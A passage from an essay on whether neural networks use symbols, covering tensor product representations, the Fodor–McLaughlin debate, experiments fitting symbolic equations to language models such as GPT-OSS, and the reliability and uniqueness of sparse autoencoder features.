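| cat dog | (4, 3) | [[1, 3], [2, 1]] |
| dog cat | (4, 3) | [[3, 1], [1, 2]] |

To find the word in first position, one multiplies each row by the role vector (1, 0) and adds the products. The top row of "cat dog" gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cat.

This example is a little too easy because each word has its own column. Suppose instead that the first position is (2, 1) and the second is (1, 1). Cat in first position is now [[2, 1], [4, 2]], dog in second position is [[3, 3], [1, 1]], and "cat dog" is their sum, [[5, 4], [5, 3]]. No row or column of this grid is cat or dog, but both words can still be recovered. To read a position, we multiply the grid by an unbinding vector, which gives 1 when multiplied with that position's role and 0 when multiplied with any other.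 For the first position this vector is (1, −1), since 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying the grid by it gives (5 − 4, 5 − 3) = (1, 2), which is cat. The vector for the second position is (−1, 2), which gives (3, 1), or dog.

Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With two numbers per role, recovery can therefore be exact for two positions but not for three. Whenever there are more positions than numbers per role, recovery becomes approximate.

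A cruder way to keep track of order is to give each combination its own vector, with one for cat-in-first-position and an unrelated one for cat-in-second-position. Addition then works, but nothing in the two vectors shows that they stand for the same word, so the scheme amounts to another phrase book. It also needs a separate vector for every combination of word and position, whereas a TPR needs only one for each word and one for each position.

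### Are the parts really there?

In 1990 Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that Smolensky's solution does not work. When somebody writes "cat dog" on paper, the word "cat" is physically there, and a machine can react to it. A mathematician can analyze the grid [[5, 4], [5, 3]] into parts that include (1, 2), the vector for "cat", but the network contains only the sum. On their view, what is not present cannot cause anything, so it would be a miracle if the network behaved as though it were sensitive to the parts. This objection is somewhat stronger because one can write the same grid as a sum in endless other ways, most of which do not involve the vector for "cat".

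The philosopher Timothy van Gelder gave the best reply in the same year by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. A representation is concatenative if tokens of its parts are physically present in it, as letters are in a written word. It is functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures exist for building it from its parts and recovering them. One of his examples was Gödel numbering, a method from logic for coding a whole formula as a single number. If cat is 1 and dog is 3, one can code "cat dog" as 2¹ × 3³ = 54 and "dog cat" as 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Neither 1 nor 3 appears in 54, but factorizing it recovers both words in the right order.

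Haugeland's definitions favour van Gelder's view. The domino game is formally equivalent to peg solitaire, even though no domino jumps over another. Haugeland's 1985 definition of a digital system also concerns procedures.

The worry about causes also has an answer. Two units in the next layer, each with weights 1 and −1 on one row of the grid, would produce (1, 2) in a single step. That layer would respond to the word in first position as genuinely as a calculator responds to a digit. But this shows only that a network could be sensitive to the parts of a TPR. Whether a given network is sensitive to them depends on what its later layers do, which researchers can test by changing one part and running the network again.

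Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted an explanation of why minds have to be systematic, and showing that some network can be systematic does not provide one. In the next few years connectionists offered many more models as answers to the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argues that it was generally unclear whether these models met it. Engineers had mostly designed the structure into them. It is a different matter if training produces such structure without anyone aiming for it.

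### Fitting an equation to a network

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this in August 2026. In their method, DISCOVER, they try to replace part of a trained network with a TPR.

McCoy and colleagues' first example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the list and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this vector and writes the reversed list, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order. They trained ten copies of the network, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of new examples.

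They then fitted an equation to the encoder's vectors:

vector = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ) + *b*

Each *f* is the vector for a letter, each *r* is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication that makes a grid. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's coordinates, here reducing a grid of 400 numbers to 64. Training sets all these values to bring the equation's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. McCoy and colleagues then discard the encoder, feed the equation's vectors to the decoder, and count how often it still outputs the whole list correctly.

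The experimenter has to decide beforehand what the roles are. McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes, which treat the list Q M Z C as follows:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

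With bidirectional roles, the decoder succeeded on at least 99.98 per cent of lists for each of the ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, as one might expect in a network that has to start from the end. Left-to-right roles and the bag of words, which amounts to plain addition, both did badly.

The failures matter because a good fit would not be evidence of structure if the equation could fit any set of vectors. The equation is not very flexible. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z, and a network's vectors need not satisfy this. The number of roles does not explain which scheme did best either, since the neighbour scheme had 729 and did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which had 21.

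McCoy and colleagues repeated the exercise with four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy was 97.3 per cent in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 99 per cent in the others. When they trained networks to alphabetize letters instead, the bag of words became a reasonable fit. So these networks rely much less on the original order when their task doesn't require it.

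### What a full stop holds

Language models are harder to study this way because they produce a vector for every text token in every layer, and no single vector has to hold a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop might come close to holding a whole sentence, since the full stop is the first text token after the sentence is complete. They examined seven language models with published weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. For each model, they trained a separate network, a reader, to reconstruct the sentence from the vector for its full stop.

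For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the readers made no mistakes with either the original vectors or vectors from an equation with the roles subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, the reader did better, strangely, with the equation's imitations than with the original vectors. It perfectly reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the imitations, but only 71 per cent from the originals, which came from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

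McCoy and colleagues take this as support for what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that a network approximates a system of symbols and would reach it only in some ideal limit. In their interpretation, the reader has learned to rely on structure that is blurred in the real vectors, and it does better when the equation supplies the same structure without the blur. This is reasonable, but the equation also has an unfair advantage because it computes its vector from the words themselves, so it can restore a word that the full stop's vector had partly lost. The result shows that the readers relied on role-and-filler structure in the vectors. It is weaker evidence that the models are approaching perfect symbols, and it doesn't show that the models themselves use the structure, because the readers were separate networks.

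The experiments on GPT-OSS itself avoid this weakness. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced its vectors for the varying part of the prompt, at every text token and in all 25 layers, and let the model continue. Roles suited to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object", worked best. The researchers also had to assume in the equation that each text token's vector holds the earlier text tokens as well as its own. With these roles and this assumption, GPT-OSS did almost as well as it had with its own vectors. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

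### Moving a word to another role

If a representation has parts, we should be able to change one without changing the others. In a TPR, this takes one subtraction and one addition. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added its vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective. They did this wherever the word was encoded according to the equation. GPT-OSS should then continue as though its input had been the second sentence.

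They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average the edits worked 90.3 per cent of the time. Here are some of the results:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
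| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

In the first kind, for example, the model reads −2 + 3 × −4, the edit changes the 3 to an 8, and the answer changes from −14 to −34.

These edits are the best available reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. The number that the model multiplies by −4 isn't visible in its activations, but when the researchers replace that number's contribution with another's, the model gets −4 times the new number.

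McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences to test whether the edits change a word's grammatical role or only its position. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", making "popular" describe the librarian moves it from fifth to eighth place both times, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, it did so at most 7 per cent of the time. With relative clauses ("the professor who advises the ambassador"), the wrong edit worked 61 per cent of the time in some cases, although the right edit always did much better. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use grammatical roles, but it doesn't keep them entirely separate from word order.

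The model also keeps the structure in different places than a page does. McCoy and colleagues could usually replace one word with another by editing only that word's vectors. Edits that moved a word to a new role became much less successful when they were limited to that word's vectors. A word's identity is fairly local, whereas its role is spread over the vectors of the text tokens that follow.

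### Combinations the equation had not met

All this is compatible with the phrase book. If the equation is flexible enough, fitting it can produce one vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective and an unrelated vector for "polite" as the object's adjective, and edits with these vectors would work just as well.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while they fitted the equation. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, and they would then test whether the equation could predict the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject. It can do so only if the network builds its vectors for words and roles in a regular way. To check this reasoning, they made two artificial encoders, one a true TPR and the other with an unrelated random vector for every combination. The equation fitted both almost perfectly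 when the fitting data included every combination, but it predicted the vectors for withheld combinations only in the true TPR.

They also set a demanding baseline, which is the score the equation would get if it had the right words but placed the unfamiliar ones at random. With *n* unfamiliar words there are *n*! possible arrangements (1 × 2 × … × *n*), so random placement would be right once in *n*! attempts, or one time in six for three words. In nearly all the networks, the equation scored well above this baseline when several combinations were new. In preliminary tests on GPT-OSS with two new combinations, where random placement would be right half the time, the equation scored 94 per cent for syllogisms and 100 per cent for programs and for all three language tasks.

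For arithmetic it scored 43 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The edits to sums had worked very well, so GPT-OSS may store a 3 in first position and a 3 in second position as more or less separate items. The failure could also have a more ordinary cause, such as noise. Arithmetic is still an odd exception, since numerals are the clearest example of symbols.

The good results depend on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added to discourage the equation from using more dimensions than it needs. Spare dimensions let it fall back on a separate vector for each combination. In three language models, accuracy on lists with five new combinations was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. I think the penalty is legitimate, since the artificial encoder without regular structure shows what failure looks like, and they chose its strength using combinations that were not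 in the final tests. But because the results depend on this choice, a failed fit is weak evidence about a network until someone has tried several settings.

The combinations were withheld only from the equation, and the network had already been trained on them. The test therefore shows that the network's vectors are regular across combinations in its training, but not how it would handle new ones. Neural networks have a poor record on new combinations. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape the vectors into a regular pattern only for the combinations it includes.

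This would give Fodor and Pylyshyn part of what they wanted. They held that a symbol system is systematic because of how it is built, so one that can represent "dogs chase cats" must also be able to represent "cats chase dogs." In a trained network, systematicity seems to come from training, and it may not hold beyond the training data. Griffiths and colleagues report that training a network to recombine familiar items can extend it considerably, but that changing the architecture has not been enough on its own.

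### What the equation leaves out

A network can pass these tests even when much of its activity is unrelated to the equation. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy calculated R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the equation accounts for. They used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs.

| Model | Kind | R² |
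|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

Engineers train embedding models to summarize a text in one vector, for use in search engines for instance. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for the language models because nobody trained them to summarize text at the full stop. That may be right, but the sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the variation that the equation misses must come from the way the three words interact or from an encoding that the equation can't express. In these language models, the equation misses 26 to 36 per cent of the variation.

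How much the equation's error matters depends on whether the rest of the network uses the part the equation misses. In one of Zhang and McCoy's small networks, which reversed lists of numbers, the equation missed 17 per cent of the variation, but the decoder still got every list right. In the language models, they instead transplanted activations from one sentence into another. Repeating this with differences calculated from the equation had almost identical effects on the output, with correlations above 0.999. This shows that the equation predicts what changes when one subject replaces another, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses the leftover part, because a calculated difference leaves that part in place.

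Another result bears directly on interchangeability. Researchers usually train one probe to find the subject of a sentence and a separate one to find the object. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated both from a single fitted equation, so that the two probes shared one list of word vectors and differed only in the role they unbound. For Qwen3-8B the calculated probes identified 99.7 per cent of subjects and 98.3 per cent of objects, compared with 99.9 per cent for each of the trained ones. One vector for "linguist" therefore serves in both positions. The match was looser for ModernBERT, where the calculated probe found 90 per cent of subjects and the trained one 99 per cent. (Zhang and McCoy derive other tools from the same equation, including sparse autoencoders.)

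Reading fillers back out of a real network is also less exact than in the cat and dog example, where the grid was available. In a network, one has to reconstruct the grid from a vector that is often much shorter. Zhang and McCoy could do this only approximately, after tuning the calculation for each network, and they say they have no principled explanation of why it works as well as it does.

The experimenter supplies the roles, so the method can confirm a guess about the structure but can't find the structure unaided. An earlier version learned its own roles, but for much smaller networks. A good fit also doesn't show that the network holds everything in the equation. A network that records only each word's position from the left would fit bidirectional roles perfectly, because the equation could fit without using the other half of each role. GPT-OSS may therefore hold less structure than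 the task-specific roles describe, although the edits show that it distinguishes the roles they moved words between.

The last limit is the choice of tasks. McCoy and colleagues point out that a programmer could write a short program that solves each task perfectly. Nobody can do that for ordinary conversation, and most of what language models do is more like conversation than like syllogisms.

### Switches made of smooth parts

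Other evidence comes from single components. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that networks can behave both continuously and almost discretely, and that language models use both kinds of behavior because language itself has both kinds of features. The choice between "is" and "are" is usually clear-cut, but the difference in meaning between "fast" and "swift" is vague. Even grammar is not always clear-cut, since "a group of students" can take either verb.

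Networks have this flexibility because many of their units apply a curve to their input. One such curve, the sigmoid, turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, so a small change in input near the middle of its range visibly changes the output. It turns 6 into 0.998 and 7 into 0.999, so the output barely responds to a change of the same size near the ends. The unit can work like a stereo's tuning dial in the middle and like its selector switch at the ends.

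Boleda's most striking examples come from older translation networks. Changing the activation of one unit turned the French translation of "the committee supported" from past to present tense, and changing another turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from feminine to masculine. The second case also shows how hard it is to alter only one thing, because changing the gender also changed the meaning: the masculine word, *partidos*, can only mean political parties.

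Larger components can be equally specialized. In the language model BERT, one attention head (a component that carries information from one token to another) links "its" sharply to the noun it belongs to, even with five tokens in between. GPT-2 has a group of heads that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and the rest copy the other name.

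Boleda considers this group of heads fairly abstract, because researchers also found it in a larger version of GPT-2 and found some of its heads active in another task. Griffiths and colleagues mention that the group breaks down when the sentence is phrased slightly differently. These claims can both be true if the individual heads are reusable but the way they combine depends on the phrasing. Even then, the group would be less general than a rule of algebra, which works however the equation is written.

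Boleda's "near-discrete" is also weaker than Haugeland's "digital". It describes a small part of a network with an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. A part can have such a role and still respond to every small difference in its input. The evidence shows that networks contain specialized parts, some of which behave like switches, but not that the settings of these parts are perfectly definite.

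### Composition and interchangeability

Composition is the better supported of the two conditions. In the small networks that handle lists, the parts and their arrangement almost always determine the output. In GPT-OSS they determine it closely enough that researchers can rearrange a sentence by editing its internal representation and get the expected result about nine times in ten. Fodor and Pylyshyn's third step, that networks have no representations with parts, is therefore false of the networks that McCoy and colleagues examined. The fourth step holds in a milder form, since these networks implement something like a symbol system, but only approximately, and language models also have a good deal of activity that the symbolic description does not capture.

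A year earlier, Griffiths and colleagues had placed symbols at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than the steps by which it solves it. On that view, a network trained on language and computer code behaves approximately like a symbolic system, but its internal workings may be quite different. McCoy, who contributed to both papers, now has evidence that some of the symbolic structure is present in those internal workings too. Haugeland's composition also requires that the parts determine what the whole means. The evidence for this is weaker, because the experimenters chose tasks in which they already knew what the parts meant.

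Interchangeability holds within narrow limits. One vector for "linguist" works for both subjects and objects, and one occupation can replace another without disrupting the rest of the sentence. But the experimenters picked words that fit equally well in every position, and the numerals in GPT-OSS failed the test with new combinations. There is also direct evidence that interchangeability fails outside such templates. The terms in a syllogism ought to be as interchangeable as the pegs in solitaire, because validity depends only on the argument's form. Griffiths and colleagues report that knowledge of the world interferes with language models' judgements of validity, as it does with people's. A model that is more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is true is not treating the terms as interchangeable.

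## Whether a network has one list of separable units

An adjective can move from one noun to another only if the network can identify which adjective it is. This is the condition of definite type, which requires a positive and reliable technique for determining which type a token belongs to. Three philosophers argued in 1990 that some networks contain nothing that such a technique could identify.

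### Sixteen sentences in one small network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from the everyday view that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and that one belief can affect what the person thinks or does while another has no effect. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have slept is closed for the season, and that the train the butler claims to have caught no longer runs. He infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would be enough to support this inference, but on the everyday view there is still a fact about which of them Clouseau used.

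Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

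Each weight in this network helps it judge many sentences, and each judgment uses many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part when the network judged some other sentence. They then trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". A conventional database would store the extra sentence as an extra entry, but the two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the sentence about fish eggs.

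They claim only that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They quote Haugeland's remark that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens", meaning that somebody who is sure that beliefs exist can use the same argument to conclude that memory doesn't work like this. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies that even the conditional claim is too strong. Quantum physics does not vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. This reply may save the claim that beliefs exist, but it doesn't show that there are symbols, because the rest of the system has to be able to tell one type of symbol from another.

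The patterns on the hidden units are more promising candidates. "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each of the other sentences has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. This is a good objection to treating the patterns as beliefs, but it matters less for symbols, which can be short-lived, like the digits on a calculator's display.

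Ramsey and colleagues also admit that the network might store its sentences separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it without changing the other sentences. They concede that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but think it is up to their critics to find one.

### More directions than dimensions

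Superposition is the best-known candidate for such a code. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has far more than *n* features to keep track of. According to the superposition hypothesis, it therefore uses many more than *n* directions and puts up with a little overlap. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, the activations *x* are a weighted sum:

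*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Each *f* is the direction for one feature, and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is never negative. There are many more directions than units, but for any input nearly all the strengths are zero.

A layer with two units and three features shows why the zeros matter. Let the directions for features A, B and C be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the products, and replace a negative sum with zero.

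| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are perfect. When two are present, the readings are correct but too weak. When all three are present, the features cancel out, and the layer looks exactly as it would if none were present.

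Larger layers have much more room for directions that barely overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a space of 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 Small, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 or −0.04. Even so, many small overlaps can add up. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that activating one feature will slightly activate others, so we need a way to tell the features that matter from the noise.

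If the hypothesis is right, Ramsey and colleagues should have looked for features in directions rather than in individual units. Each unit takes part in many features, so inspecting units one at a time won't separate the features, even though each has its own direction, which a researcher can strengthen or remove.

This only partly answers them, though, because they were asking about whole propositions, and the directions that researchers have found mostly resemble concepts. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own units. Chalmers finds this impressive, but considers a record of a model's active concepts only a step towards a record of its thoughts. The concepts "dogs" and "fur" can both be active without the model representing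 that dogs have fur.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The superposition hypothesis says that the directions exist but not what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn them from a large sample of a network's activations. It has two parts:

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

The first line is the encoder, which calculates from the activations *x* how active each latent is. The function σ sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to a constant vector *b*_d to produce *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has units.

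Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the original version, *S*(*z*) is the sum of the latents' activations. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input and learn nothing of interest. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

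The loss has no term for meaning or for what the network does next. It would be the same if the later layers ignored some of the directions. Grindrod has a good analogy for the risk. If you print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns will be identical. You can rebuild the words from a shared stock of columns, but the columns are not parts of what the words mean.

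### On, off and how strongly

In one respect, a latent is digital in Haugeland's sense. Its activation is exactly zero for most inputs, and there are no borderline cases of zero. A JumpReLU latent also has a gap between zero and its threshold in which no activation can fall. But once a latent is active, its activation can vary continuously.

How strongly a latent is active can matter. Grindrod looks at which latents of a small model are active for the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Four of them contribute noticeably, at 45, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of their maximum activations. The strongest responds to "grow" and its other forms and, according to its automatically generated description, more weakly to words like "rise" and "expand". A researcher who records only that this latent is active loses some of the evidence about what it is responding to.

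The sharp line between on and off also belongs to the SAE, not to the network it describes. The network's next layer receives *x*, not *z*. The SAE sets a value just below a threshold to zero, but the direction is still present in the activations and can affect the output. In a TopK SAE, a latent can even turn off only because another latent's value has risen above its own. Haigh's point about digitality applies here too, since the network may not read the activations digitally even though the SAE does.

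Haugeland also requires reading to be reliable. A latent that activates on some mentions of watermelon but not others would be a poor way to read whether a text is about watermelon. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

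They drew 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. After they removed latents that were too rare to test or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, 2,061 remained. Most responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret did not, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from found 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated it.

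So 6 per cent of these easily interpreted latents are unreliable detectors of what they seem to detect. The share could be higher or lower among the four-fifths that Tian and colleagues had to leave out. A latent with low sensitivity isn't necessarily vague, since it may respond quite definitely to something narrower than its examples suggest. One known cause of this narrowing is feature absorption. If one latent stands for women's names and another for the name Lily, a text about Lily activates both, and the SAE can reduce its penalty by turning the first into "women's names other than Lily", which is a definite type but not one anybody would have guessed. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger.

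### Six latents or nine

Even if each latent were perfectly definite, two SAEs could still give different lists of units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves out no features) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

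A network might not have a single list of separable units. For example, a network might represent objects that each have one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). One SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while another might learn nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the network represents a blue square by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square". Their sum has length √2, or about 1.41. Since SAEs normally keep every latent's direction at length 1, a "blue square" latent must have an activation of about 1.41 to reproduce this sum.

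| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |

Both lists describe the data perfectly, but the longer one has the lower penalty whether we count active latents or add up their activations. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to learn the nine combinations. The number of latents this takes grows quickly. With ten colours and ten shapes, the longer list has 100 entries and the shorter one 20, so we should expect larger SAEs to learn more combinations.

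Most people would prefer the list of six, because the list of nine hides what a blue square and a blue circle have in common, but the loss does not reward showing this. Haugeland's definition of a type offers a better way to choose. Tokens belong to the same type if the rules treat them the same way. If the later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, "blue" is a type and the shorter list is right. If they respond differently to each combination, the longer list is closer to the truth. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS does the first with adjectives and, perhaps, the second with the numbers in a sum.

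### What larger lists add, and the parts of Einstein

Leask and colleagues looked for the same effects in real SAEs. They trained eight on the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 latents to 98,304.

Leask and colleagues compared the lists by stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on the reconstruction error. Some latents, which they call novel latents, reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others, called reconstruction latents, increased the error because the smaller SAE already contained their information and the sum now counted it twice. Adding reconstruction latents helps only if one also removes their counterparts from the smaller SAE.

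Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE were novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. They could turn the smallest SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and swapping the others, and on average the error fell at both kinds of step. The smaller lists are therefore incomplete. The largest SAE still had an error of 1.14, compared with 2.72 for the smallest, so its list may be incomplete too.

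To test whether latents are atomic, they trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of only 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system was broken down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

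The meta-SAE accounts for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so this list does not fully describe the Einstein latent. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it too is biased towards sparse descriptions. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and Grindrod considers their argument too preliminary to rely on.

The Einstein latent could still be a symbol if it had parts, since Haugeland counts a formula in algebra as a token even though it has parts. The more important question is whether the network uses the parts, for instance by drawing on "Germany" when a question about Einstein requires it. A meta-SAE can't show that because it analyzes only the directions.

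### Different starts, different lists

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice, changing only the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order.

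The latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

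Some of these orphans are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, but the other SAE had nothing like it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in 5 per cent or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per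 cent.

Removing the stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Older SAEs that use the sum of activations as their penalty matched one another much more closely, with 81 per cent of latents stable and almost none unstable, but they reproduced less of the variation in the activations (83 per cent against 89).

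Gerasimov and colleagues also found a pattern in the disagreements. The unstable latents of different SAEs lie in much the same region of the space, although their individual directions differ. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, where 20 of those directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even though this data had a correct list of directions, the SAEs could find the plane but could not reliably find the directions in it.

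### Good scores with random directions

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its scores on standard tests, but these scores are a poor guide to whether it has found the right units. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and sparsity.

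When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types found almost none (one matched only 3 of the 3,200), though they reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation. Real features are not equally common, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with some directions much rarer than others. All four types now reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the directions and the others found between 7 and 9 per cent. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common.

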